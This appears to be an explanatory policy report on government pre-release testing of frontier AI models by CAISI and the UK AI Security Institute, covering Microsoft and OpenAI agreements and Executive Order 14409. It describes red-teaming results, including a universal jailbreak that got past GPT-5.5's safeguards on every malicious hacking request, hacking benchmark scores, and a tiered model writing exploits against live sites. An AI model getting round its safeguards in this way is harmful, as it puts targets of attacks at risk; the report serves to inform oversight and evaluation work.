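The transparency report is more informative because Microsoft named the documents it had signed. Its research agreement with NIST is a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract that lets a federal laboratory and a company work on a project together. Microsoft cited the CRADA and its memorandum with CAISI as the basis for the research on testing methods. For outside evaluation of its own models, it cited only the CAISI memorandum and its collaboration agreement with the UK AI Security Institute.

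The contract appears to cover the research, while the testing of Microsoft's models for the US government rests on a memorandum that is probably not binding. This is an inference from how Microsoft described the documents, and the CRADA itself might contain more. If the inference is correct, Microsoft has made its binding commitment where it risks least, because joint work on methods can't delay a product.

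Microsoft also has not said who chooses which models are tested. It reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, while CAISI has completed perhaps two evaluations a month across all companies. Most of the 2,500 were presumably minor features that no government needs to see, but the institutes can still test only a handful of Microsoft's releases, so it matters a good deal whether they or the company choose them.

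Neither government appears to have published test results for an MAI model so far, although Microsoft had submitted its newest model to CAISI by June if that month's press report about all five companies was right. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* doesn't mention government testing and refers readers to a technical paper for the safety evaluations. Microsoft said that "an independent third party" had assessed its July cyber model and found no critical problems, but it didn't name the assessor.

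In the transparency report, Microsoft wrote that it had worked with eight "firms and government research institutes" on biological, chemical and cyber risks. It did not say how many of the eight were government institutes, what they tested or what they found. But it described its own five-step testing of an image generator in detail, including a change it made because the model sometimes drew children unprompted. Microsoft can evidently write a useful account of a safety test, although it may need permission to publish a government's findings.

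### Two institutes of very different size

The British institute is much better equipped for this work than CAISI, with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's July comparison. The table includes that comparison and what is known about each institute's partners.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | About $15 million | Just under $90 million |
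| Staff | About 30 | More than 90 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Place in government | Inside NIST, in the Commerce Department | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Companies it works with | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft |
| Security links | TRAINS Taskforce, with the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Energy | National Cyber Security Centre |

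The British figures for money and staff were calculated from Transformer's ratios, and the American staff figure is the America First Policy Institute's estimate from May, so all of these are approximate.

The bill the House science committee approved in June would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, still less than a quarter of the British figure. Lawmakers had wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding the ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST. It has little chance of passing whole in this Congress, because most Democrats objected to the way it would override state laws.

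Transformer described CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and singled out Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But a staff of 30 can't spend weeks attacking a model, study how it affects lonely users and evaluate the latest Chinese release all at once. According to Transformer, the companies' own reports on their summer models listed several flaws that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

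The British institute also has closer ties to the top of its government than CAISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. The institute moved into the prime minister's own department in July 2026. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister, whose office published the letter the next day. CAISI's director reports to the head of NIST, several steps from the White House, and in July Transformer described CAISI as "sidelined".

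CAISI has the advantage of belonging to the government with the most influence over these companies. All five are American and have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said that only legislation could let the British institute compel a company to hand over a model. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the British government announced plans in October to adjust its laws to deal with AI security threats, but a month later the institute was still relying on the companies' goodwill.

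The UK's access to new models also depended on Washington's goodwill. In September, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed only after 17 days.

The two institutes still work together. In July they tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Microsoft could save some effort by letting them test its models jointly too, although the UK institute would then have to wait whenever the US institute did.

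In February, Microsoft also joined OpenAI in funding the Alignment Project, the British institute's fund for research on keeping AI under human control. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) put the fund at more than £27 million, of which OpenAI gave about £5.6 million. The money pays for outside research, so it is unlikely to sway test results, but the institute would look more independent if it didn't take money from a company whose products it tests.

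Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on early access to models. They want it to help set requirements for private testing firms and do more research, for example on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. The research half of Microsoft's agreement would fit that plan well, because the institute can keep improving its tests and studying how people use Copilot even when it has no new model to test.

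## OpenAI gives the government GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber to test

OpenAI named two models in its testing work with the government, whereas Microsoft didn't name the models it would share with CAISI. On 5 May, the day CAISI announced its new agreements, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had given officials early access to GPT-5.5, its newest general model, for national security testing (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*, Reuters). According to a longer Reuters report by Rozen and Godoy, Lehane also wrote that OpenAI was working with CAISI to test GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for defensive security work.

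OpenAI had already described CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5 in the system card it released with the model on 23 April. The work on GPT-5.5-Cyber was new, and its timing raised a harder question because OpenAI was about to give that model to customers.

### What CAISI found in GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave CAISI two versions of GPT-5.5 before the model's release, according to the system card. One was close to the version OpenAI planned to launch, and the other refused fewer requests. When CAISI's security experts tested the model's hacking ability, they used the near-launch version until it refused a request, then switched to the other.

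In biology, CAISI and other agencies examined whether the model could give experts technical help in invented scenarios relevant to national security. They found no broad increase in ability over a version of GPT-5 that didn't refuse requests. The comparison measures only how much the danger had grown since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, not how dangerous GPT-5 already was. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below its top rating, "Critical". It gave the model the same rating for hacking.

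GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models at competition-style hacking challenges and at finding software flaws. But the experts who tested it by hand saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, in finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets.

OpenAI summarised all this in four short paragraphs, without scores or the number of tasks. It didn't credit CAISI with any change to the model or say when CAISI had access. It did give dates for SecureBio, a non-profit group that tested early versions from 2 to 9 April and finished two weeks before the release.

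### How close GPT-5.5 came to Mythos

The UK AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.5 before release, and much more is known about the results of its tests. It ran the model on 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and on the simulated company network it had used to test Mythos. The table's scores come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, except GPT-5.4's result on the network attack, which comes from OpenAI's system card.

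| UK AI Security Institute test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks, average success | 52.4% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| Complete 32-step network attacks | None | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

These results can't show which of the two leading models was better. The percentages and error margins in the system card are consistent with only 21 expert-level tasks. If each model made five attempts at each task, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos in 72. On the network attack, the models differed by one run, and both completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average.

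The scores also changed between publications. In the system card, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 66.7% of first attempts at the expert tasks, the second-best result of any model, and completed the network attack only once. A week later, the institute reported the higher figures in the table. It had reported 73% for Mythos in early April but used 68.6% in this comparison. Changes in the tasks or the number of attempts might explain the differences, but either way a three-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

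The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is more convincing, and it is larger than the assessment by CAISI's experts might suggest. This may be because the two institutes looked at different things. A person questioning a model for a few hours would see how well it handles each step, while the British institute had the model work through a long attack on its own, where small gains in reliability at each step add up.

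Like Mythos, GPT-5.5 got stuck on the IT part of Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation. It had successes on the company network, but that network had no defenders.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found a similar improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios at least once, against 5 for GPT-5.4, and the average success rate rose from 9% to 26%. Each success also cost much less. Irregular concluded that the model would significantly help a novice or moderately skilled attacker, though it did worst at avoiding detection. These results are not fully independent of the British ones, because Irregular helped the institute build its harder tasks.

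Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability to Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just 16 days after Anthropic unveiled Mythos.

### The three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access to the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI offers the middle level through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checks the identity and work of security professionals before giving them a less restricted service.

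| Level | Who could use it in May 2026 | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary users | General work, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Defenders whom OpenAI had vetted and approved | Reviewing code, analysing malware, finding flaws and checking fixes |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure, after stricter checks | Authorised attacks on systems to test their security |

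For the middle level, OpenAI relaxed the filters around the model. To make GPT-5.5-Cyber, it trained the model itself to accept more security requests. OpenAI didn't intend this first version to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and warned that it might not beat GPT-5.5 on every test. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos, as one would expect of a more permissive GPT-5.5.

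OpenAI gave an example involving a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it wouldn't attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the live site and successfully tested it on a practice server.

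Attacking a live website is a crime unless the owner has ordered it, and the request can look the same either way. OpenAI therefore relied on checking customers, limiting what they could use the model for, and monitoring them afterwards. From 1 June it also required individual users of the most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who took over such an account would gain its privileges.

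GPT-5.5-Cyber was in effect a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards that some customers could use. CAISI had good reason to test it, because it would refuse fewer requests than the standard model, whose refusals protect the public.

### Did CAISI test GPT-5.5-Cyber before anyone used it?

OpenAI's public statements give this order of events:

- **23 April:** OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and described the government's tests of it.
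- **30 April:** Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would start giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders" within days, as Dataconomy (2026) reported. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* added that the federal government would be among the users.
- **5 May:** Lehane wrote that OpenAI was working with CAISI to test the model.
- **7 May:** OpenAI opened the limited preview.
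- **22 June:** OpenAI released a stronger version and mentioned "pre-deployment testing" with CAISI for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

CAISI tested GPT-5.5 before the public could use it, but nobody has published the dates of its work on GPT-5.5-Cyber. Lehane's post, as Reuters reported it, could describe tests that were nearly finished, just starting or still being planned. If CAISI was still testing on 5 May, it had two days to find a problem and persuade OpenAI to fix it before the preview.

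OpenAI wrote on 7 May that alpha testers (people who try an unfinished product) had already used the model to attack critical systems as a security exercise and to confirm serious flaws. The testers may have been OpenAI staff or outside partners. It isn't known whether CAISI had seen the model by then.

OpenAI's June statement is the best evidence that CAISI tested GPT-5.5-Cyber before release. But "deployment" in that statement could mean the May preview or the stronger version of 22 June, and OpenAI gave no results. Testing before release is therefore plausible but unproven, and no public evidence shows that CAISI tested the model before anyone used it.

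CAISI would have covered part of the risk in any case, because it had already tested a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and the first GPT-5.5-Cyber was supposed to be about as capable. But CAISI could not have learned from that test which requests GPT-5.5-Cyber would accept, or how well the checks on its users worked.

### Wide access or a small group

OpenAI and Anthropic had models of similar ability but released them very differently. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing and a few dozen other organisations, to give defenders a head start while it worked on safeguards. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT with safeguards and offered the less restricted versions to people who applied.

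OpenAI told Nextgov/FCW that "responsible, trusted access" would let defenders move faster than attackers could adapt, and contrasted this with restricting such tools to a very small group. At a briefing for officials in April, Lehane said wider access would help organisations such as local water utilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). This is a fair point, because a large bank or software company can join a scheme like Glasswing but many small organisations with weak security can't.

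The weakness of OpenAI's approach is that it depends on the public model's safeguards. The British institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version the institute received kept it from checking whether the final ones worked.

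OpenAI had other evidence from separate tests in which outside experts tried to get past the safeguards. The final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified from those tests, but the experts' attacks may not have been as good as the British one. OpenAI also monitors accounts and can suspend suspicious ones. Still, it would have had a much stronger case for a public release if it had first fixed the configuration and let the institute try again.

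The Decoder suggested that the British results made Anthropic's caution look unnecessary, or that Anthropic was actually short of computing power, which Anthropic has denied. The results only weakly support the first suggestion, since the same testers had found a way around OpenAI's safeguards. They also show that defenders had a short head start, because an attacker now needed only a jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

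### The stronger model of June

The GPT-5.5-Cyber that OpenAI released on 22 June was better at hacking as well as more permissive. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compared it with the standard GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, June |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro: finding flaws in complex software | 63.1% | 69.8% |
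| ExploitGym: turning known flaws into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The largest gain was in writing exploits, the skill that had most worried people about Mythos. CAISI's April results for GPT-5.5 were therefore a poor guide to the June model, even though it kept the same name as in May. OpenAI still limited the model to vetted defenders and said it was discussing its next releases with the White House. Three days later, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6.

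In August OpenAI reorganised its access scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.5-Cyber remained available in the Red tier, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported.

OpenAI also published a comparison in which GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of higher-risk security requests and GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2% even in the Blue tier, where OpenAI had removed the external filters, so nearly all of the remaining refusals must have come from the model's training. GPT-5.5-Cyber probably also refused many requests. To measure the most that GPT-5.5 could do, CAISI would have needed a version that refused even fewer requests than the one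 OpenAI gave its most trusted customers.

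## May 2026: the announcement disappears and agencies fight over who tests

NIST published its announcement of the three new agreements on Tuesday 5 May 2026. CAISI took it down that Friday, according to a Washington Post story summarised in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). On Monday 11 May the old link showed the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page", Rozen reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. It later sent visitors to CAISI's general website, which didn't include the details. The Commerce Department and the White House didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions. The three companies didn't either, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

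NIST doesn't appear to have restored the page. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, a senior House Democrat, was still asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the removal (Khanna, 2026, *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*). Only the announcement had been online, but Khanna wrote that CAISI had removed "documentation regarding model-testing agreements", which could suggest that the agreements themselves had been there too.

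Part of the announcement survives in an email NIST sent to its mailing list. The email contains the first two paragraphs, which name the companies and say that CAISI will test their models before release. It leaves out the later passages on unguarded models, classified testing and the 40 completed evaluations, but stored copies of the page preserve the full text.

### Why CAISI took the page down

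Reuters found no explanation for the removal. CAISI's own staff were told to take the page down but not why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The text of the president's draft order later showed that the article was wrong about other things, so this detail may be unreliable.

*The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reported that the Post's sources attributed the page's removal to "sensitivity" in the White House. One possible reason is that NIST had just described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, while some White House officials wanted to give much of that work to the intelligence agencies.

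The White House was also trying to calm the industry. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared AI testing to drug approval. Within hours the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote on X that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". By Thursday the administration was distancing itself from tighter rules, and on Friday, the day the page disappeared, a lobbyist told Politico that "there is no clarity". The page may have disappeared simply because announcing government tests of models before release looked bad that week.

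The fight between agencies seems the more likely reason, because the Post's reporters presented the removal as a sign of it. Deleting the page would also have been an odd way to reassure the companies, since the testing was voluntary and they had already agreed to it. But the evidence for either reason is thin, because it comes from anonymous officials and no one has explained the decision on the record.

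The Next Web also mentioned a worry, raised by unnamed officials, that foreign spies might target the government's access to unreleased models. Deleting a web page would not protect that access.

Nothing suggests that the agreements lapsed. Less than two weeks after the announcement page disappeared, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, reportedly told President Trump that leading labs had agreed to let CAISI test their models. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) described this as one of Sacks's arguments against a new executive order. It would have been a poor argument if the agreements had just collapsed. Microsoft was still citing its memorandum with CAISI later in the year. The page's redirect to CAISI's website doesn't show that the work was continuing, although The Next Web took it as a sign that it was.

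### Spy agencies or the Commerce Department

The Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, to evaluate new AI models. Commerce officials opposed the idea because their department already had CAISI. The Post story *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, made the dispute public on 11 May. It quoted one person who called the dispute a "knife fight".

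The intelligence agencies' best argument is that they know what real attackers can do. A civilian tester can see that a model has broken into a practice network, but may not know whether the method is new to a foreign intelligence service or one its hackers have used for years. Both the answer and the tools needed to find it may be classified.

In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said these agencies had also become less dependent on the companies. Earlier tests had involved "a lot of hand holding", with developers explaining what they expected a model to do. The official thought the government was now ready to take a model and work on it alone. This would be an improvement, because a tester who relies on the developer's explanations is likely to look where the developer is already looking.

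Commerce argued that it already had a working system and experts with advanced degrees, and that intelligence agencies would scare companies off. It also warned that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon if intelligence agencies ran it. American AI companies sell abroad, and a foreign bank might hesitate to use a model that a US intelligence agency had examined in private for three months.

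The trust argument has limits. Anthropic was letting the NSA use Mythos while it fought the Pentagon in court, and the NSA had belonged to CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce since 2024. Companies evidently accept some contact with intelligence agencies. They may still prefer a civilian office to be in charge, especially if participation is voluntary.

A civilian office can also publish its findings more easily. Senator Budd's office argued in June that open findings help outside researchers and testing organisations, many of which work with the AI companies. This is true, but CAISI had published few detailed results on American models, so in May the benefit was still mostly potential.

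Another reason to keep some of the testing away from the NSA is that it also breaks into foreign networks. If a model found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the NSA might want to keep it secret for a while, even though everyone else would be better off with a patch. Commerce has a conflict of interest too, because its job is to help American companies compete with China. The Post noted that moving the tests to the intelligence agencies could lead to closer scrutiny of the risks.

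The officials also disagreed about whether testing should be compulsory. One of the Post's sources said some people in the intelligence agencies and elsewhere thought it should be. If it were, Commerce's argument about trust would matter much less, because companies could no longer withdraw. "They're re-litigating everything on AI policy right now," said Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

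Industry-friendly officials and advisers were wary of both plans. To them, any government review could slow American companies down, whichever agency ran it.

Several people outside the administration thought both sides should have a role. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have access to the most capable hacking tools. He also wanted Commerce involved, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*, and said "across the government, we should be looking at these capabilities".

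Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, agreed that the intelligence agencies should help but thought they shouldn't run the whole process. No agency has all the necessary experts, and the NSA is not the obvious agency to judge whether a model could help someone make a toxin.

This is the most convincing position, and Biden's 2024 memorandum had already divided the work in much the same way. But dividing the work this way doesn't settle who decides when the NSA and the civilian office disagree, which was much of what officials were fighting over in May.

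### The draft order

While the agencies argued, the White House was drafting an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Early versions were tougher than the one that reached Trump. Officials had considered requiring early government access to new models, and some wanted to make that access a condition of federal contracts, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*. A contract condition would have put pressure only on companies that wanted government business, but it would not have needed a new law. By 20 May the plan was voluntary, and it put off deciding what to do if testers judged a model dangerous.

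Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become one of the main people pushing for it. According to Frazier's account of Politico's reporting, Bessent worried that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and other critical infrastructure. Some officials and industry figures also doubted whether Cairncross had the technical knowledge for the job. The White House defended him, citing praise from OpenAI and Microsoft executives.

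Before the order's text came out, reporters gave different accounts of who would do the testing. Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, described a coalition of national security and civilian agencies. Axios (2026), in *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*, reported that it was unclear which agencies would be involved. The Next Web later wrote that the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate. It credited Axios with obtaining the text, but Axios had described only a summary shared by a source.

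The draft leaked the day after the planned signing. Politico published it, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full, so readers can check the earlier reports against it.

| Report | Account of the draft | Text of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | A formal mandate for CAISI, and reporting duties for companies | No mention of CAISI; access to models is voluntary |
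| Mitchell | Office of the National Cyber Director writes the framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA write it; the National Cyber Director is consulted |
| CyberScoop | NSA runs classified tests; NIST helps define which models count | NSA's director decides which models count; NIST's director is consulted on the process |
| Axios | Access at least 90 days before public release | Access for up to 90 days before release to "trusted partners" |

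CyberScoop was closest to correct about the agencies. Mitchell may have seen or heard about an older version of the draft. The Next Web's claim about CAISI is wrong for this draft, and nothing in Axios' report supports it.

The draft therefore gave Commerce a minor role. NIST's director was only one of several officials whom the three lead agencies had to consult, and was not among those the NSA's director had to consult before deciding whether a model was covered. The lead agencies were to coordinate with others "as appropriate", so CAISI could still have taken part in the work it had been doing since 2024, but only if they invited it.

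The National Cyber Director's office didn't get its intelligence centre either. The draft doesn't mention the centre or the Director of National Intelligence. It gives the most important decision to the NSA, which is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. It also gives Treasury a large role. One person in the tech industry told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that it was "not clear" what expertise Treasury had. Treasury probably got the role more because of Bessent's concern about the banks than because of any skill at testing models.

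The draft was more precise than NIST's announcement because it specified that the government would see a model before any selected customers did and would help choose those customers. But it covered only models with advanced hacking abilities, so it would not have applied to a model that was dangerous only in biology.

### Why Trump didn't sign

Trump was due to sign the order in the Oval Office on Thursday 21 May, with technology executives watching, but called the ceremony off a few hours beforehand. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", without saying which. He added that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) also reported that he was worried about losing America's edge in AI.

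Sacks seems to have played a large part in the postponement. Politico reported that he raised the industry's concerns with Trump on Wednesday night, arguing that the companies were already cooperating and that federal reviews could slow them down. *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026) cites a senior White House official as saying that Sacks also feared voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". According to Frazier, neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance that the president would postpone the signing.

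Technology executives' role is less certain. Axios reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and the Post reported that their calls helped to change his mind. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reported that Musk and Meta both denied this, saying the conversations took place only after Trump had decided. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) attributed the postponement to several chief executives being unable to attend the ceremony. That might explain a delay, but not why Trump criticised the text.

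The draft's wording gave him little to fear. It ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a company that didn't want to wait could decline to take part. But a company that waited 90 days could easily have fallen behind one that didn't. Tech companies had pushed for 14 days.

Sacks's fear of compulsion also had some basis. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, although it didn't need this order to do so.

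Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had pushed the other way, urging the president to sign and seeking more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists only two notable changes: the limit was cut from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary was added to the officials to be consulted.

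## June 2026: an executive order adds a second testing channel, and CAISI stops publishing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after calling off the public ceremony. BGR, a lobbying firm, noted that he signed it in private. The order created a second way for the government to test AI models before release. It put three agencies other than CAISI in charge of this testing, which covers only hacking ability. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

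Much of the order deals with defending computer networks, including the clearinghouse for software flaws that became GOLD EAGLE. Section 3 covers the testing, and its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

### Who runs the tests and who decides

Section 3 makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security) the lead agencies. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for companies to submit models. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who would act through NIST's director.

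Under the order, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its hacking ability passes a threshold. The NSA's director sets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. As in the May draft, that list includes nobody from Commerce.

The order is ambiguous about the role of the NSA's director. It gives the director "such a determination" just after a sentence that mentions both setting the threshold and sharing assessments with developers and researchers. Budd took this to mean that the director also decides when to share assessments. If so, a company might need the NSA's permission to learn how its own model performed. The order also doesn't specify who checks a particular model against the threshold, only that companies can ask "the Federal Government". In practice, the NSA would presumably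 do it.

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet them, and the public can't comment on them as it usually can on federal standards. A secret threshold makes a release harder to plan, but it also prevents a company from tuning a model to score just below it.

It was unclear whether the lead agencies could do the work, and the order provided no new money. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described CISA as "in tatters". The agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and it had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead on AI risks across the government. The NSA had kept most of its budget but lost leaders in a political purge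 in 2025.

### What the 30 days come before

Under the framework, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before release to selected partners, which may be well before release to the public. Several reports did not make this distinction. Axios, for example, wrote on 12 June that the government would get access up to 30 days before public release. For Mythos Preview, the period could have begun on 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic gave the model to the Glasswing partners on 7 April. If the period were counted back from public release, it would never have begun, because Anthropic had no plans to sell the model generally.

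This is an improvement on CAISI's May agreements, which NIST described as covering models before they are "publicly available". But the order sets no minimum period, so a company could offer two days and still comply. It also sets no interval between release to partners and release to the public, and doesn't specify how to count the 30 days if a company sells a model to everyone at once.

The partners are supposed to use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure. In the order, Trump also told Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

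An AI developer that joins the framework accepts that officials will help choose which partners get its best models first. Ropes & Gray warned that this could create tiers of companies and give those at the top a competitive advantage. The White House had already objected to Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, although it had no formal say.

### Confidentiality and the ban on licensing

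The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. Limits on use could be especially valuable to a company because they might, for example, stop an agency from using a model lent for testing to attack a foreign network. NIST mentioned no such limits in May.

The order lists these subjects but leaves the terms to be negotiated. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or another law. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that keeping sensitive information about many companies' models in federal systems would attract attackers, and that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

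Section 3 ends with the draft's clause ruling out compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, publishing or selling new AI models.

But the clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. Ropes & Gray thought a voluntary scheme could also become compulsory in practice, though more slowly, if enough companies joined that staying out began to look irresponsible.

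### From 90 days to 30

The order is nearly identical to the May draft that Gizmodo printed, except that it sets a shorter period and adds the Commerce Secretary to those consulted.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and Vice President Vance's former counsel, called the shorter period "a minor win" for the industry and for David Sacks, who had argued against the draft. But Cooksey thought Sacks had lost overall, because the government would still set the standard for covered models and help choose the partners. The Brennan Center reported that Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

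The Brennan Center objected that thirty days may be too short for the testers and the company to agree on what a result means, and for the company to fix the problem and have the fix checked. The objection applies even more strongly to defenders, because a model that finds hundreds of flaws in widely used software could leave other companies with months of patching. Ninety days would have helped with that, but the developer would have had to wait longer. A commentary in Lawfare had described even the 90-day version as about as mild as a serious government response could be.

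The other change gave Commerce a little more standing. The draft required the lead agencies to consult NIST's director, while the signed order requires them to consult the Commerce Secretary "through" the director. The agencies will probably still deal with the director, but as someone speaking for a cabinet member. CAISI's views could reach the lead agencies this way.

The order doesn't mention CAISI by name. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer now at the security company HackerOne, told Axios that "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore" and that people would ask whether its role was being "reduced or simply redefined". A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about it.

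Axios also cited a person familiar with the matter who said that CAISI had been told to take down its announcement, the web page that disappeared in May, while the White House worked out the order. That supports the view that the page was removed because of the fight over who would test models, although the claim still rests on one anonymous source.

### CAISI's agreements and the order compared

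| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| In charge | CAISI, a civilian office | Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Risks | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber only |
| Models | Not publicly specified | Those above a classified threshold |
| Access before release | Before public release; length not published | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Tests after release | Yes | Not mentioned |
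| Choice of early users | No known role | Government and company choose together |
| Secrecy | Mostly unclassified tests, with classified ones possible | Classified tests |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

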